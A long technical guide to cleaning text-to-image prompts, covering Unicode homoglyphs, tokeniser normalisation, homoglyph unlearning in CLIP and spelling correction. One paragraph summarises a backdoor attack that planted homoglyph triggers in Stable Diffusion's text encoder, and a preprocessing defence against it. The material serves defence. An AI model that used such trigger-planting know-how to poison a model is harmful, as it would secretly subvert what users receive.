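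**Mapping look-alikes** uses a table to replace each suspicious character with its Latin counterpart. The Unicode Consortium publishes such a table, confusables.txt, although some of its entries are unsuitable for repairing text. Mapping has to happen before the prompt is converted to lower case. Lower-casing turns the Greek capital Η, which looks like a Latin H, into η, which looks more like an n.

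When a system finds an unusual character in a word, it can accept the word, repair it or warn the user. Repair is suitable when the word has only one sensible reading, such as "rеd" with a Cyrillic letter. A warning is better when the character could be deliberate, and it should identify the character because the user can't see the difference. Keeping the original prompt lets the user undo a bad repair.

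This is how the steps treat seven characters. None of them is invisible, so the deletion step leaves them all alone.

| Character | NFC | NFKC | Script | Entry in confusables.txt | Action in an English prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin A (U+0041) | unchanged | unchanged | Latin | none | accept |
| Greek Α (U+0391) | unchanged | unchanged | Greek | A | repair in a Latin word |
| Cyrillic А (U+0410) | unchanged | unchanged | Cyrillic | A | repair in a Latin word |
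| ê (U+00EA) | unchanged | unchanged | Latin | none for plain e | look at the whole word |
| Å (U+00C5) | unchanged | unchanged | Latin | none for plain A | look at the whole word |
| Digit 0 (U+0030) | unchanged | unchanged | any | capital O | look at the whole word |
| Full-width Ａ (U+FF21) | unchanged | A | Latin | A | repair through NFKC |

The standard tools therefore repair neither of the errors in "A rêd ball 0n green grass". Normalisation keeps the accent, the script check accepts both words, and the Unicode table turns the zero into a capital O without removing the accent. The cleaning step can instead try the plain letter and keep the change only if the new word is in a dictionary and the original is not. This fixes "rêd" and "0n" and leaves "crêpe" and "3D" alone. It would still turn "Mötley Crüe" into "Motley Crüe", because "motley" is an English word, so the rule also needs a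 list of names.

Older evidence from language systems suggests that this kind of repair helps but is incomplete. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger and colleagues, 2019) replaced letters with similar-looking ones that people could still read easily, and the systems' performance fell by up to 82%. Three defences, including rule-based recovery, improved the results substantially, but none restored performance to its level on clean text.

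### What the tokenisers already clean

The tokeniser already performs some of these steps. OpenAI's CLIP code uses the ftfy library to repair garbled encodings. With its default settings, ftfy also converts full-width letters, straightens curly quotation marks, removes many control characters and applies NFC. It doesn't remove zero-width spaces or joiners, or change accents or homoglyphs. The tokeniser then converts the text to lower case, so the Greek Α in "Α city in bright sunshine" reaches the encoder as α, which no longer looks much like a Latin letter.

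Other versions of the same tokeniser clean less. The fast version in Hugging Face's Transformers library applies NFC, tidies spaces and converts to lower case, but does not use ftfy. A full-width letter that OpenAI's code replaces can therefore remain in another program that runs the same image model.

T5, which Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use alongside CLIP, has a tokeniser built with Google's SentencePiece library. The tokeniser applies a version of NFKC but, unlike CLIP's, keeps capital letters. SentencePiece's default rules also turn a zero-width space into an ordinary one. A zero-width space inside "red" would therefore produce "r ed", and a spelling corrector that runs before the tokeniser would not catch this error. It is safer to delete such invisible characters before tokenising.

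To find out what a system cleans, a developer can tokenise a correct prompt and an altered one and compare the token IDs. If the IDs are identical, the alteration cannot affect the picture. The test takes a fraction of a second and needs no image generation. If a model uses both CLIP and T5, the developer needs to test both tokenisers.

### Comparing skeletons

The Unicode Consortium designed its table for comparing names, for example to stop someone from registering a copy of "paypal" with a Cyrillic а. It describes a procedure that turns each name into a "skeleton":

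1. Split accented letters into a letter and an accent.
2. Delete invisible characters.
3. Replace every character with the representative that the table lists for its group of look-alikes.
4. Split accented letters again, in case the replacement introduced new ones.

Two names with the same skeleton are confusable. When text mixes writing directions, as when English and Hebrew appear together, the full procedure first puts the characters in the order they appear on screen.

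A skeleton is unsuitable as a cleaned prompt, because the representative of a group isn't always the character the writer meant. The table turns the digit 1 into a lower-case l and 0 into a capital O. It also replaces m with the two letters rn, which look like an m in many fonts. The developer michaelbutler found this pair in a software library's copy of the data and suspected a bug, because rn was the only look-alike listed for m. The skeleton of "10 maple trees on a farm" is "lO rnaple trees on a farrn", so a cleaning step that passed on the skeleton would damage a correct prompt.

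The standard warns that developers should "definitely not" use these mappings to normalise names, and that skeletons can change between Unicode versions. The consortium released new data files for version 18 in 2026, so a developer who relies on a particular entry, such as the one for m, should check it after each update.

Skeletons can still help if the cleaning step only compares them and never sends them to the image model. The program can compute the skeleton of every dictionary word in advance. When "mоon" arrives with a Cyrillic о, its skeleton is "rnoon", the same as that of the ordinary word "moon", so the program substitutes the dictionary's "moon". rurban's *C++ Identifier Security using Unicode Standard Annex 39* describes a proposed GCC compiler warning that works on the same principle. It reports a new name in a program if its skeleton matches that of an existing name, but leaves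 the new name unchanged.

The order of the steps also affects the result. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the developer paultendo found characters that normalisation and the look-alike table convert to different letters. The old-fashioned long s (ſ) becomes an s under NFKC and an f in the table, so "ſhip" correctly becomes "ship" if NFKC runs first, but "fhip" if the table comes first.

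### Names and other languages

Struppek and colleagues suggest two simple defences: a detector that blocks prompts with non-Latin characters or warns the user, and a table that maps homoglyphs to Latin letters. They object to both because such filters would generally stop people from writing in other scripts, including names and places that have no Latin spelling. Image models also tend to draw Western scenes by default. Users can easily steer them elsewhere by adding a character from their own script, and the filters could prevent this.

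This objection is strong against a rule that checks the whole prompt at once. Checking each word separately avoids much of the problem, because people normally write a whole name in one script. "A street in Москва at night" contains two scripts, but each word contains only one. The next table applies the simplest such rule, which accepts a word if one script covers all its characters.

| Word | Scripts | Result | Is it right? |
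|---|---|---|---|
| Москва | Cyrillic | accept | yes |
| rеd with Cyrillic е | Latin and Cyrillic | flag | yes |
| ㅇf for "of" | Korean and Latin | flag | yes |
| Α in "Α city", with Greek Α | Greek | accept | no, misses a homoglyph |
| ѕсоре, all Cyrillic | Cyrillic | accept | no, misses five homoglyphs |
| ọf for "of" | Latin | accept | no, misses a look-alike |
| HλLF-LIFE | Latin and Greek | flag | no, the name is deliberate |

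The rule protects foreign words, but it misses one of the main examples in the study by Struppek and colleagues. Their Greek Α replaces a complete one-letter word, so the word has no Latin letters for it to clash with. A second check can catch this case. If a non-Latin word stands among Latin ones and every letter has a Latin look-alike, the program substitutes the look-alikes and keeps the result only if it is an English word. "Α" becomes "A" and "ѕсоре" becomes "scope", while "Москва" stays unchanged because it doesn't turn into an English word.

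The second check can also be wrong. It would turn the Russian word "сор", which means litter, into "cop". The Unicode Consortium warns that searching for whole words like this flags many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings. Requiring the result to be an English word should reduce these false alarms, but a warning is still safer than a silent repair. A lone foreign character between English words, like those Struppek and colleagues inserted for their measurements, should also trigger a warning, because there may be no English word to restore.

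Neither check catches ọ or Å, because both characters belong to the Latin script. This is a serious gap, since ọ had the largest effect on pictures of people. Blocking everything outside the basic English alphabet would close it, but it would also block "phở", "Malmö" and "Beyoncé". The dictionary rule for "rêd" works better. It changes "ọf" to "of" and leaves "phở" unchanged, as long as "pho" is missing from the dictionary or "phở" is on the list of names.

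Ready-made script checks permit some combinations of scripts, so developers should check which ones. The standard's "Highly Restrictive" level allows Latin letters with Korean, Japanese or Chinese ones, so its script rule alone would let "ㅇf" pass. The next, less strict level also allows Latin with Arabic. The Unicode Consortium's draft for version 18 goes further and counts a mixture of Latin and Chinese characters as a single script. These choices make sense for user names in countries where people mix scripts every day. For English prompts, a simple test for two scripts in one word is stricter and easier to predict.

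Struppek and colleagues also point out that people who run a model on their own computer can easily bypass a filter. This matters if the user wants to produce offensive pictures, but much less if a stray character got into the prompt by accident, because then the user gains nothing by turning the filter off.

### Retraining the encoder to ignore homoglyphs

Struppek and colleagues prefer to change the encoder and leave the text alone. Their method, homoglyph unlearning, starts with two copies of CLIP's text encoder. The original, E, stays fixed, and the copy, E′, learns to treat chosen homoglyphs like Latin letters. Training minimises

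L = −mean S(E(z), E′(z)) − Σₕ mean S(E(z′), E′(z′ ⊕ h))

S is the cosine similarity between two vectors, and z and z′ are ordinary English prompts. z′ ⊕ h is z′ with one Latin letter replaced by the homoglyph h. The first term keeps the copy close to the original on normal text. The second trains the copy to give the altered prompt the same vector that the original gives the clean prompt. For example, if z′ is "A red ball on green grass", the copy might receive it with a Greek ο in "on", but it has to produce the vector for the Latin version.

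The researchers trained on five homoglyphs for 500 steps, each using 128 clean prompts and another 128 for each homoglyph. Training took about 25 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. Before training, BLIP-2 detected African people in 99.1% of the pictures with ọ and 12.3% of those without it. Afterwards, the figures were 13.9% and 11.6%. For the Korean character, both figures were 0.8% after training. The Greek letter still had a small effect, raising the share of Greek-looking buildings from 3.7% to 8.3%.

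The retraining reduced quality only slightly. The FID score, which measures how much generated pictures differ from real photographs, rose from 17.05 to 17.22 (lower is better). CLIP's accuracy at recognising objects in the ImageNet collection fell from 69.82% to 68.66%. Both tests used English text, so they don't show whether the new encoder still captures the meaning of Greek or Korean words.

Unlearning also covers only the characters in its training set. The Unicode table lists about 6,565 characters, so at 128 prompts each, a single training step would need more than 840,000 prompts. A developer could train on a sample of the characters at each step, but adding a homoglyph to a text table takes only one more line. Unlearning makes more sense for someone who distributes a model and cannot control how others prepare their prompts.

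A homoglyph can also be a trigger planted by an attacker, who trains the text encoder to follow a hidden prompt when that character appears and to behave normally otherwise. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, reproduced such an attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using an Oriya and an Armenian look-alike for o. One triggered the prompt "A lightning strike" and the other "A blue boat on the water". Their defence changed the prompt before it reached the encoder, which cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0% for both characters. It first mapped homoglyphs to the 52 upper-case and lower-case English letters, then replaced or translated words and added random typos. Ordinary users would not want those later changes, and the mapping should be enough by itself because it removes the trigger, although the experiment didn't test it separately.

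A mapping table can replace only the characters it contains. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo compared images of characters and found hundreds of Latin lookalikes missing from the Unicode table. Nearly half of them resemble l, i or j, which are little more than a vertical stroke. The script check can still flag many of these when they appear inside a Latin word, even if the table doesn't list a replacement.

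## Correcting misspelled words without damaging correct ones

The character checks leave "A rde ball on green grass under a blue skky" unchanged. Repairing "rde" and "skky" requires a spelling corrector, a program that replaces words missing from its dictionary with similar words that are in it. This works well for "skky". But image prompts contain many correct words that the dictionary lacks, such as artists' names, and the corrector may replace those too.

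### Finding candidates

Norvig (2007), in *How to Write a Spelling Corrector*, published a complete corrector in about half a page of code, and programmers have since rewritten it in more than twenty other programming languages. It handles one word at a time:

1. Look the word up in a list. Norvig's list has 32,192 words, which he took from about 1.1 million words of books and frequency lists. If the word is there, leave it alone.
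2. Otherwise, build every string that is one edit away and keep those that are in the list. If there are none, try two edits. If there are still none, return the word unchanged.
3. Of the remaining candidates, choose the one that occurs most often in the text.

An edit deletes a letter, swaps two neighbouring letters, replaces a letter or inserts one. A word of n letters allows n deletions, n − 1 swaps, 26n replacements and 26(n + 1) insertions, which add up to 54n + 25 strings, or 187 for "rde".

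| Edit to "rde" | Strings | English words among them |
|---|---|---|
| delete a letter | 3 | re |
| swap two neighbours | 2 | red |
| replace a letter | 78 | rye, roe, rue, ode |
| insert a letter | 104 | ride, rode, rude |

Five of the 187 are duplicates, so the program has 182 different strings to look up. A swap counts as one edit here, so "red" and "ride" are equally close to "rde".

All the words in the table are now tied, so the program picks the most frequent one. "Red" is more common than "ride", "rode" or "rude" in most modern English, so it should win, which is right for the ball. But the program would make the same choice in "a knight who rde through the forest", where the user meant "rode". The word list can also cause errors. Norvig's code splits text at apostrophes, so every "we're" in his books adds one to the count for "re". In text with a lot of dialogue, "re" could outnumber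 "red", and the program would then change the prompt to "a re ball".

"Skky" is much easier. It has 241 one-edit strings, but "sky" is the only common word among them, so frequency doesn't matter.

Allowing two edits produces far more strings, 90,902 for "something" by Norvig's count. Some are common words that have little to do with the typed one. "The" is the most common word in English and is two replacements away from "rde", so a program that ranked all candidates purely by frequency would change "a rde ball" to "a the ball". Norvig avoids this by ranking every one-edit word above every two-edit word. As a result, his program turns "adres" into "acres" instead of "address" and "juse" into "just" instead of "juice", so the prompt "a glass of orange juse" would become "a glass of orange just".

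### Weighing the candidates

A better ranking combines how common a word is with how likely people are to misspell it in this particular way. If w is the typed word, the corrector should choose the candidate c with the highest

P(c) · P(w | c)

P(c) is the probability of the word c in ordinary text, and P(w | c) is the probability that someone who means c types w. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, P(c | w) = P(c) · P(w | c) / P(w), because P(w) is the same for every candidate and so can't affect the choice. The model is called the noisy channel because it treats a typo as a correct word distorted by a noisy communication line (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*).

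The second factor comes from lists of known misspellings. For "red", it is the number of times people typed "ed" as "de", divided by the number of times "ed" occurs. For "ride", it is the number of times they left out an i after an r, divided by the number of times "ri" occurs. A developer with prompt logs could collect such misspellings from consecutive prompts in which a user corrected a single word.

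Jurafsky and Martin work through the misspelling "acress" with word counts from 404 million words of American English and published error counts.

| Candidate | P(w \| c) | P(c) | Product × 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| across | 0.0000093 | 0.000299 | 2.8 |
| actress | 0.000117 | 0.0000231 | 2.7 |
| acres (extra s before the last one) | 0.0000321 | 0.0000318 | 1.0 |
| acres (extra s at the end) | 0.0000342 | 0.0000318 | 1.0 |
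| access | 0.000000209 | 0.0000916 | 0.019 |
| caress | 0.00000164 | 0.00000170 | 0.0028 |
| cress | 0.00000144 | 0.000000544 | 0.00078 |

"Across" scores highest, although the writer of the original sentence meant "actress". Dividing each product by their total gives "across" a probability of 37%, "actress" 36% and "acres" 27%, assuming that the intended word is one of the candidates. A corrector that returns only the top candidate would change "portrait of an acress in a velvet gown" to "portrait of an across in a velvet gown" without showing how uncertain the choice was. The neighbouring words would identify the right candidate, but this corrector doesn't use them.

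Some systems raise P(c) to a power λ, tuned on test data, because the two probabilities come from different sources and may not be equally reliable. For "acress", any λ below about 0.99 ranks "actress" first, so the unweighted result is weak evidence of the intended word.

Norvig hoped for an accuracy of 80% to 90%, but his program corrected 75% of 270 misspellings in the set he used during development and 68% of 400 in a final set. It couldn't correct 5% of the first set and 11% of the second because the intended word was missing from his list. Other misspellings were too many edits from the intended word. For example, "perpul" is more than two edits from "purple", so the program can't correct "a perpul flower".

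Both test sets contain only misspellings, so the percentages measure how many errors the program repairs but not how often it damages a correct word.

### What three common tools do

*ProTIP* tested three free Python tools on misspelled image prompts: the dictionary correctors Autocorrect and pyspellchecker, and the grammar corrector Gramformer.

Autocorrect, the most helpful of the three in these tests, builds on Norvig's program. The documentation of an early release, PyPI's *Python 3 Spelling Corrector*, gives a single example, in which the tool changes the word "HTe" to "The". *ProTIP* used version 0.3.0, the next minor release. The tool has changed a great deal since then. McCallum and Sondej describe a multilingual corrector in *autocorrect 2.6.1*, its package page, and newer releases accept whole sentences. The keywords in ecosyste.ms' *Autocorrect*, a registry's copy of the project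 page, include Czech, Polish, Russian, Turkish and Ukrainian. Anyone who installs Autocorrect today will get a different program from the one *ProTIP* tested and should check its behaviour again.

According to its documentation, pyspellchecker has dictionaries for English, Spanish, German, French, Portuguese, Arabic and Basque. By default, it looks for words within a Levenshtein distance of two and treats those that occur more often in its frequency list as more likely. The documentation strongly recommends a distance of one for longer words, probably because the number of two-edit strings grows roughly with the square of the word's length. A distance of one is also more cautious for image prompts, since each extra edit allows more unrelated words as corrections.

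Gramformer, released in 2021, is a library for detecting, highlighting and correcting grammar errors. Grammar depends on the whole sentence, so a grammar corrector can change words that are spelled correctly. This could help with some errors that a dictionary misses. But many image prompts aren't sentences. "Castle, sunset, oil painting, wide angle" has no verb or articles, and a grammar corrector might add some or rearrange the words, even though nothing was wrong with the prompt.

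| Tool | What it corrects | How it chooses | Main risk in an image prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrect 0.3.0 | single words | similar spelling and word frequency | replaces names and rare words |
| pyspellchecker | single words | up to two edits, then word frequency | the same, and more so at two edits |
| Gramformer | grammar of a sentence | the whole sentence | rewrites lists of keywords |

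None of the three tools comes with rules for image prompts, so a developer has to decide which parts of the prompt to pass to the tool and put the rest back afterwards.

### Neural correctors

A neural corrector learns from pairs of misspelled and correct text, so nobody has to write rules for proposing and ranking corrections. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) surveys several designs built for language systems, none of them made for image prompts.

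The semi-character recurrent neural network (ScRNN), from 2017, represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between. "Gerat" and "great" therefore have the same representation, which makes scrambled letters inside a word easy to repair. "Rde" is harder to correct to "red" because the swap changes the last letter. Some correct words also share a representation, such as "trail" and "trial" or "form" and "from", so the network has to use the surrounding words to distinguish them.

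ScRNN can produce only words it saw during training and marks everything else as unknown. In 2019, Pruthi and colleagues compared keeping the unknown word as typed, replacing it with a word that is neutral for the task, and passing it to a more general corrector. They were classifying text, where a neutral word does little harm. In an image prompt, it would replace an artist's name or a species of bird. Keeping the typed word is the safest choice for prompts, because most unknown words in them are probably correct.

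Another design, the contextual denoising autoencoder, is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It uses the surrounding words to predict the clean version of misspelled text. It encodes words from their characters, so it doesn't depend on a fixed vocabulary the way ScRNN does.

Some translation systems train correction and translation together. One part of the network produces the translation, another reconstructs the clean sentence, and training reduces a weighted sum of their errors. An image model could in principle learn the same way, but this would require retraining it, which a preprocessing defence is meant to avoid.

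How well a neural corrector works depends on the errors it was trained on. Sperduti and Moreo describe experiments in which language systems trained on one kind of artificial typo did noticeably worse on other kinds. A corrector trained on random letter changes in news articles might have the same problem with the errors people make in image prompts, and it would have seen few of the words in those prompts.

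### Why a wrong correction can be worse than a typo

Over-correction means changing text that was already right. Jurafsky and Martin warn that a basic noisy-channel corrector tends to replace rare but correct words, such as names, with more common ones. This happens because a word's prior probability, P(c), is high for common words and close to zero for names that rarely appear in the corrector's training data.

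For an image model, a bad correction is often worse than the typo it was meant to fix. A typo usually leaves parts of the word intact, so the model may still draw the right thing. A bad correction is always a dictionary word, which the model will try to draw. For example, if a user asks for "a corridor in the style of Giger", after the Swiss artist who designed the monster in *Alien*, and the dictionary doesn't contain his name, the nearest word is "tiger", and the image will probably have tiger stripes.

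Dictionary size matters a great deal. Jurafsky and Martin cite a 2005 study in which a dictionary of 100,000 words covered only 73% of the different words in a collection of web queries. The missing words included "pics", "xbox", "clipart" and "mallorca", which would all be reasonable in an image prompt.

Larger dictionaries can miss typos that match obscure words. A "veery" is a North American thrush, so a dictionary that includes it will accept "a veery tall tower". Norvig was reluctant to add rare words because his program would choose a rare word one edit away over a common one two edits away. Early researchers had similar worries, but according to Jurafsky and Martin, a 1989 study found that larger dictionaries worked better in practice. This is even more likely to hold for prompts, where unusual words are common.

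Google researchers took this approach furthest in 2009, with a list of the ten million most frequent words in a large sample of web pages. The list contains misspellings, but a correct word usually occurs more often than its misspellings. The system can therefore compare words with similar spellings and contexts, and treat the most frequent one as correct.

The same idea should work with prompt logs. If "kawaii", a Japanese word for cute, appears in thousands of prompts from many users, it belongs in the dictionary, whereas a spelling like "kawaai" that appears in only three is probably a typo. Counting users is safer than counting prompts, because one person may paste the same misspelling into hundreds of prompts.

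It isn't always clear what counts as an error. Sperduti and Moreo point out that "labor" and "labour" are both standard and that correction can remove dialect. A corrector with an American dictionary may change "colour" to "color", which keeps the meaning but gives the encoder different tokens and so can change the picture. Correcting dialect words is riskier because it can change the meaning too. If the dictionary lacks "bairn", a Scottish word for child, the corrector may delete one letter and turn "a sleeping bairn" into "a sleeping barn".

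### Text the corrector should leave alone

Google's system also had a list of tokens that it never changed, including numbers, punctuation and single letters. Image prompts need a longer list. Each replacement in this table is one or two edits away from the original. Whether a tool makes these replacements depends on its dictionary.

| Protected text | Example | Possible damage | How to recognise it |
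|---|---|---|---|
| names | Monet | money | lists of artists, places and characters |
| style terms | chibi, lofi | chili, loft | frequent words in prompt logs |
| invented words | catterfly | butterfly | often impossible, so only suggest |
| other languages | ein roter Hund | hunt | language detection |
| weighting syntax | (red:1.3) | lost brackets or number | the interface's own parser |
| learned trigger words | sks | sky | list of installed add-ons |
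| lettering for the picture | a sign reading "DONUTZ" | donuts | quotation marks, words such as "reads" |

Capital letters help to identify names but aren't enough. Many people type prompts entirely in lower case.

Invented words are the hardest to protect because no list can contain them. Someone who asks for a "catterfly" probably wants a cross between a cat and a butterfly. Millière's experiment with DALL-E 2 showed that image models can produce meaningful images from such words. The corrector would change "catterfly" to "butterfly", which is two edits away, and the prompt would no longer describe a hybrid.

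The corrector should leave a prompt unchanged if it lacks a dictionary for the prompt's language. Detecting the language of a few words is unreliable, particularly if they include names, so it helps to count the unknown words before correcting any. If half the words are missing from the English dictionary, the prompt is more likely to be in another language than to contain that many typos, and the corrector should not change it.

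Some image-generation programs accept weighting syntax, which sets how strongly they follow part of a prompt. In several Stable Diffusion interfaces, `(red:1.3)` gives "red" 1.3 times its normal weight. Norvig's function for splitting text keeps only letters, digits and underscores, so it would reduce this expression to "red", "1" and "3". Joining these with spaces would give the model two stray numbers and no weight. The corrector must therefore record each word's position, change only the word's letters, and copy everything else exactly.

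A trigger word is a made-up word, such as the popular "sks", that a user teaches the model by training it on a few pictures. A user who has trained the model to associate "sks dog" with their own dog can then ask for "sks dog on a beach". If the corrector changes "sks" to "sky", the model will draw some other dog. The software keeps a list of the add-ons it has loaded, so it can protect their trigger words automatically.

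This suggests that the program should first mark the protected parts of the prompt, then look up the remaining words, find and score candidates for the unknown ones, and decide what to do with each. Marking has to come first because a replacement may change a protected part so much that the program can no longer recognise it.

### Misspellings that belong in the picture

Lettering needs special care because the user may want the misspelling, as in a shop sign with a playful name or a child's drawing with the words "I luv you". Image models already struggle with such requests. *Imag-Eval* reports that in 30% of the failures inspected among prompts with typos, the lettering had a different misspelling from the requested one. It doesn't give the number of failures, so the figure shows that such substitutions happen but not how often a user should expect them.

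A spelling corrector can't fix this problem, because it arises after the model has received the prompt, and it would add another. If a sign was meant to read "DONUTZ" and the corrector changed it to "DONUTS", even a perfect image model would draw the wrong sign.

This matters more as models get better at lettering. *Imag-Eval* reports a word error rate, which compares the words in the picture with the requested ones. An exact match scores 0, and many extra words can push the score above 1. In the benchmark's most demanding test, Stable Diffusion XL scored 5.55 and DALL-E 3 scored 4.25, so correcting a letter in the prompt would have made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 0.29. With a model that accurate, any change the corrector makes to a sign's wording is likely to appear in the picture.

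One example from the benchmark shows why the rest of the prompt should still go through the corrector. The prompt asks for a yellow "airplaine" next to two black sinks, with a sign that has the correctly spelled text 'Yellow airplane'. Z-Image-Turbo's picture got full marks for colour, position and size, but the annotators read the sign as "Yellow aiplane". A corrector that skips quoted text would repair "airplaine" and leave the sign's wording alone. One picture isn't enough to tell whether the typo in the description caused the mistake on the sign.

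Quotation marks don't reliably identify the text meant to appear in an image. The *Imag-Eval* prompts use double quotes, single quotes and sometimes none, as in a sign that "reads Purple Apple". Single quotes are also easy to confuse with apostrophes, as in "dog's". A program can also look for words such as "reads", "says" or "titled" and leave the words that follow unchanged, up to the next punctuation mark. This will occasionally leave a real typo uncorrected, but that is usually a smaller mistake than altering text the user wanted in the image.

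### When to correct automatically

Suppose that a correct repair has a benefit b and a wrong change does harm h, both compared with leaving the word alone. If the probability that the repair is right is p, correcting automatically pays off on average when

p · b > (1 − p) · h, or p > h / (b + h)

If a wrong change is three times as bad as a correct repair is good, then h = 3, b = 1, and p must exceed 0.75. Below that, the program should suggest the change or leave the word alone. These values are only an example, and developers have to choose their own for each product. Many typos don't affect the picture, so the benefit may be smaller than it seems. If only one repair in four makes a visible difference, the average benefit falls to 0.25 and the threshold rises to 0.92.

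Jurafsky and Martin describe a similar safeguard in advanced correctors, which change a word only if the candidate's log probability exceeds that of the typed word by a margin θ. If the candidate and the typed word are the only possibilities, the rules are equivalent when θ = log(h/b), which is about 1.1 for h = 3 and b = 1 with natural logarithms.

The probability p must account for the chance that the typed word was already right. In the *PromptSet* check of prompts written for language models, only 33% to 40% of the flagged words were real mistakes. A program that corrected every flagged word would be right at most 40% of the time, even if it always found the best candidate. If a list of protected words removed nine out of ten false alarms and no real errors, 83% to 87% of the remaining flagged words would be mistakes. At the higher figure, a word like "skky", with one plausible candidate,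 would have a p of about 0.87 and pass the threshold. "Acress" would have a p of 0.87 × 0.37, or about 0.32, and fail.

If the user is present, the program can also suggest a correction instead of making it. A suggestion takes a little attention, say 0.1 on the same scale, but a wrong one does no other harm if the user notices and declines it. Suggesting is then better than doing nothing when p is above 0.1, and automatic correction is better than suggesting only when p is above 0.97.

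| Situation | p = 0.05 | "acress", p = 0.32 | "skky", p = 0.87 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody to ask, as in a batch job | leave | leave | correct | correct |
| user can accept or decline | leave | suggest | suggest | correct |

A corrector's own scores are rarely accurate enough to serve as p. A developer can instead group the proposed changes by score, check about a hundred in each group by hand, and use the share that are right as p. If 75 out of 100 are right, the true share could easily be anywhere from 66% to 84%, so the group needs a larger sample if the threshold falls within that range. When a user declines a suggestion, the program can add the original word to that user's dictionary, as many correctors do.

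Even a corrector that rarely changes correct words can do more harm than good, because most words are correct. For example, 1,000 words of prompts, or about 38 prompts of typical length, might contain 20 misspelled words. A corrector that repairs 80% of the errors fixes 16, which is better than either of Norvig's results. If it also changes 1% of the 980 correct words, it spoils about 10. Although the number of wrong words falls from 20 to 14, only 62% of the changes are right, well below the threshold of 0.75. With h = 3 and b = 1, the harm outweighs the benefit by 29 to 16.

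The result depends heavily on how many errors there are to begin with. This table keeps the other assumptions the same.

| Misspelled words per 1,000 | Fixed | Spoiled | Share of changes that are right | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 9.9 | 45% | −21.7 |
| 20 | 16 | 9.8 | 62% | −13.4 |
| 50 | 40 | 9.5 | 81% | +11.5 |
| 100 | 80 | 9.0 | 90% | +53.0 |

Nobody knows how often words in image prompts are misspelled. Jurafsky and Martin give estimates of 1% to 2% for people carefully retyping printed text and 10% to 15% for web queries, although the second figure probably counts queries that contain an error rather than misspelled words. The rate for prompts may well lie between the two.

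Suppose a set of prompts contains 20 misspellings per 1,000 words. A corrector that fixed all 20 but changed 3% of the correct words would spoil about 29, doing more harm than good. One that fixed only 16 but changed 0.3% of the correct words would spoil about three. In this example, a developer gains more from a better list of protected words than from a cleverer way of finding candidate corrections.

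## Errors that sound right or form real words

A dictionary check misses real-word errors, such as "a read ball" or "a rad ball" for "a red ball" ("rad" is slang for excellent and a unit of radiation). Jurafsky and Martin cite studies in which 25% to 40% of spelling errors formed valid English words. If image prompts are similar, even a perfect corrector for non-words would miss at least a quarter of the errors. Some real-word errors occur when a phone's autocorrect replaces an ordinary typo with the wrong word.

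Sound and context help with different errors:

| Error | Example | Does a dictionary flag it? | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| phonetic non-word | semetary for cemetery | yes | sound, to find the right word |
| homophone | read for red | no | context to notice the error, sound to find the right word |
| typo that forms another word | bell for ball | no | context to notice the error, edit distance to find the right word |

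### What image models do with sound-alike words

CLIP's encoder receives token numbers, so it has no direct information about how a word sounds, though spelling patterns may carry some. In 2022, people noticed that the made-up word "Crungus" produced much the same creature in different image models. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) suggests that the encoder associates "cr" with words like "crush", "ung" with "fungus" and "us" with Latin species names. *Kiki or Bouba?* (2023) looks for made-up words that resemble real ones, such as "donudo" for "doughnut", by combining letter similarity with how well the pictures match the real word.

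In *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation* (2024), Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 a text encoder that works from pronunciation. The invented word "blour" then produced mixtures of flowers and flour, and "broin" mixtures of brains and bones. Ordinary Stable Diffusion doesn't have this encoder, so the result doesn't show what it would generate for a typed misspelling.

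In another experiment, they used the normal encoder and gave the model the midpoint between the vectors of two prompts, such as "a photo of a calf" and "a photo of a cave". For 62% of such pairs, at least two of the ten pictures showed both things. An unclear word could therefore produce a picture of both a calf and a cave. The experiment didn't use misspellings, though, and nobody knows how often a misspelling produces a vector halfway between two words.

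Training the encoder on pronunciation can cause new mistakes. *IPA-CLIP* (2023) added pronunciation to CLIP, and one version of the model confused "block plane", a carpenter's tool, with "buckle" because the two sound similar.

Neither these studies nor *ProTIP*, whose three tools work from spelling and grammar, put a phonetic corrector in front of an image model. The evidence for the methods below comes from language systems.

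### Phonetic keys

A phonetic key is a short code that is meant to be the same for words that sound alike. Soundex, which dates from around 1920, was an early way to match differently spelled names in census records. Jurafsky and Martin give its rules:

1. Keep the first letter.
2. Drop every later a, e, h, i, o, u, w and y.
3. Replace b, f, p and v with 1; c, g, j, k, q, s, x and z with 2; d and t with 3; l with 4; m and n with 5; and r with 6.
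4. If neighbouring letters gave the same digit, keep it only once.
5. Cut the code to three digits, or fill it up with zeros.

Soundex encodes "read" as R300 by keeping the r, dropping the e and the a, turning the d into 3 and adding two zeros. "Red", "reed", "ride", "rude", "rad" and "root" have the same code, as does the typo "rde". Soundex can suggest "red" for "read", but it gives no basis for preferring "red" to "rude".

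Metaphone, from 1990, follows English spelling more closely than Soundex. For example, it drops the k from "kn" at the start of a word and treats "ph" as f. It also ignores most vowels and writes d as T, so all five words get the code RT. It is no better than Soundex at choosing between them, but it does better on some errors.

| Words | Soundex | Metaphone |
|---|---|---|
| red, read, reed, ride, rude | R300 for all | RT for all |
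| purple, perpul | P614, P614 | PRPL, PRPL |
| cemetery, semetary | C536, S536 | SMTR, SMTR |
| physical, fisikle | P224, F224 | FSKL, FSKL |
| knight, night | K523, N230 | NT, NT |
| flower, flour | F460, F460 | FLWR, FLR |

Both keys match "perpul" to "purple", which Norvig's program could not do because the two are too many edits apart. Soundex fails to match "semetary" to "cemetery" because it always keeps the first letter. Metaphone gives different codes to "flower" and "flour", although many people pronounce them the same way.

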